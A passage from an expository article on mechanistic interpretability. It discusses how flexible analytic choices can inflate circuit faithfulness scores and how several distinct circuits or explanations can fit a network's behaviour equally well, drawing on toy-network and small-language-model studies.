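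*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven analytic choices together and cites Miller and colleagues, who found that seemingly insignificant changes can strongly affect faithfulness scores. A researcher who tries many settings and reports the best one could make almost any circuit look good. Choosing the corruption, threshold and score before looking at the held-out images would prevent this.

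### When several circuits pass

Even perfect scores may not single out one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that did the whole task without error. These circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each as a sequence of logical steps, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

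The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the count, though the trend was no longer significant beyond four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this variety is probably harmless. The count of 85 includes every circuit with a perfect score, minimal or not, so adding an edge that changes nothing to a working circuit increases the count. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate. They acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from large transformers, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should demonstrate it.

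Yavuz found a milder version in language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to identify an intermediate person or place to reach the answer, such as Simba to reach Scar. Patching 12 neurons usually made it give the intermediate answer instead. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. When patching the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. The effects carried over to rephrased questions but were much weaker on other questions, which is a good reason to require tests on held-out images.

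One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction, so one circuit can have several valid interpretations. For example, "this head joins image patches along an outline" and "these layers separate objects" could both be correct.

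*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes finding a circuit that matches a behaviour from finding the only one. For image classifiers, finding one that matches may be enough. If two separate sets of heads can each group the hose with the right machine, the model contains a segmentation circuit with a backup, and either set can be called a segmentation circuit, though not the only one.

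The harder case is when two explanations fit all the tests but differ on whether the model groups at all. Suppose one says that the heads follow the hose, and the other that they mix tokens of similar colour. Testing the hose in alternating colours might help, because the two explanations predict different labels for column 7. More photographs of single grey objects would not, because both explanations predict the same map for them.
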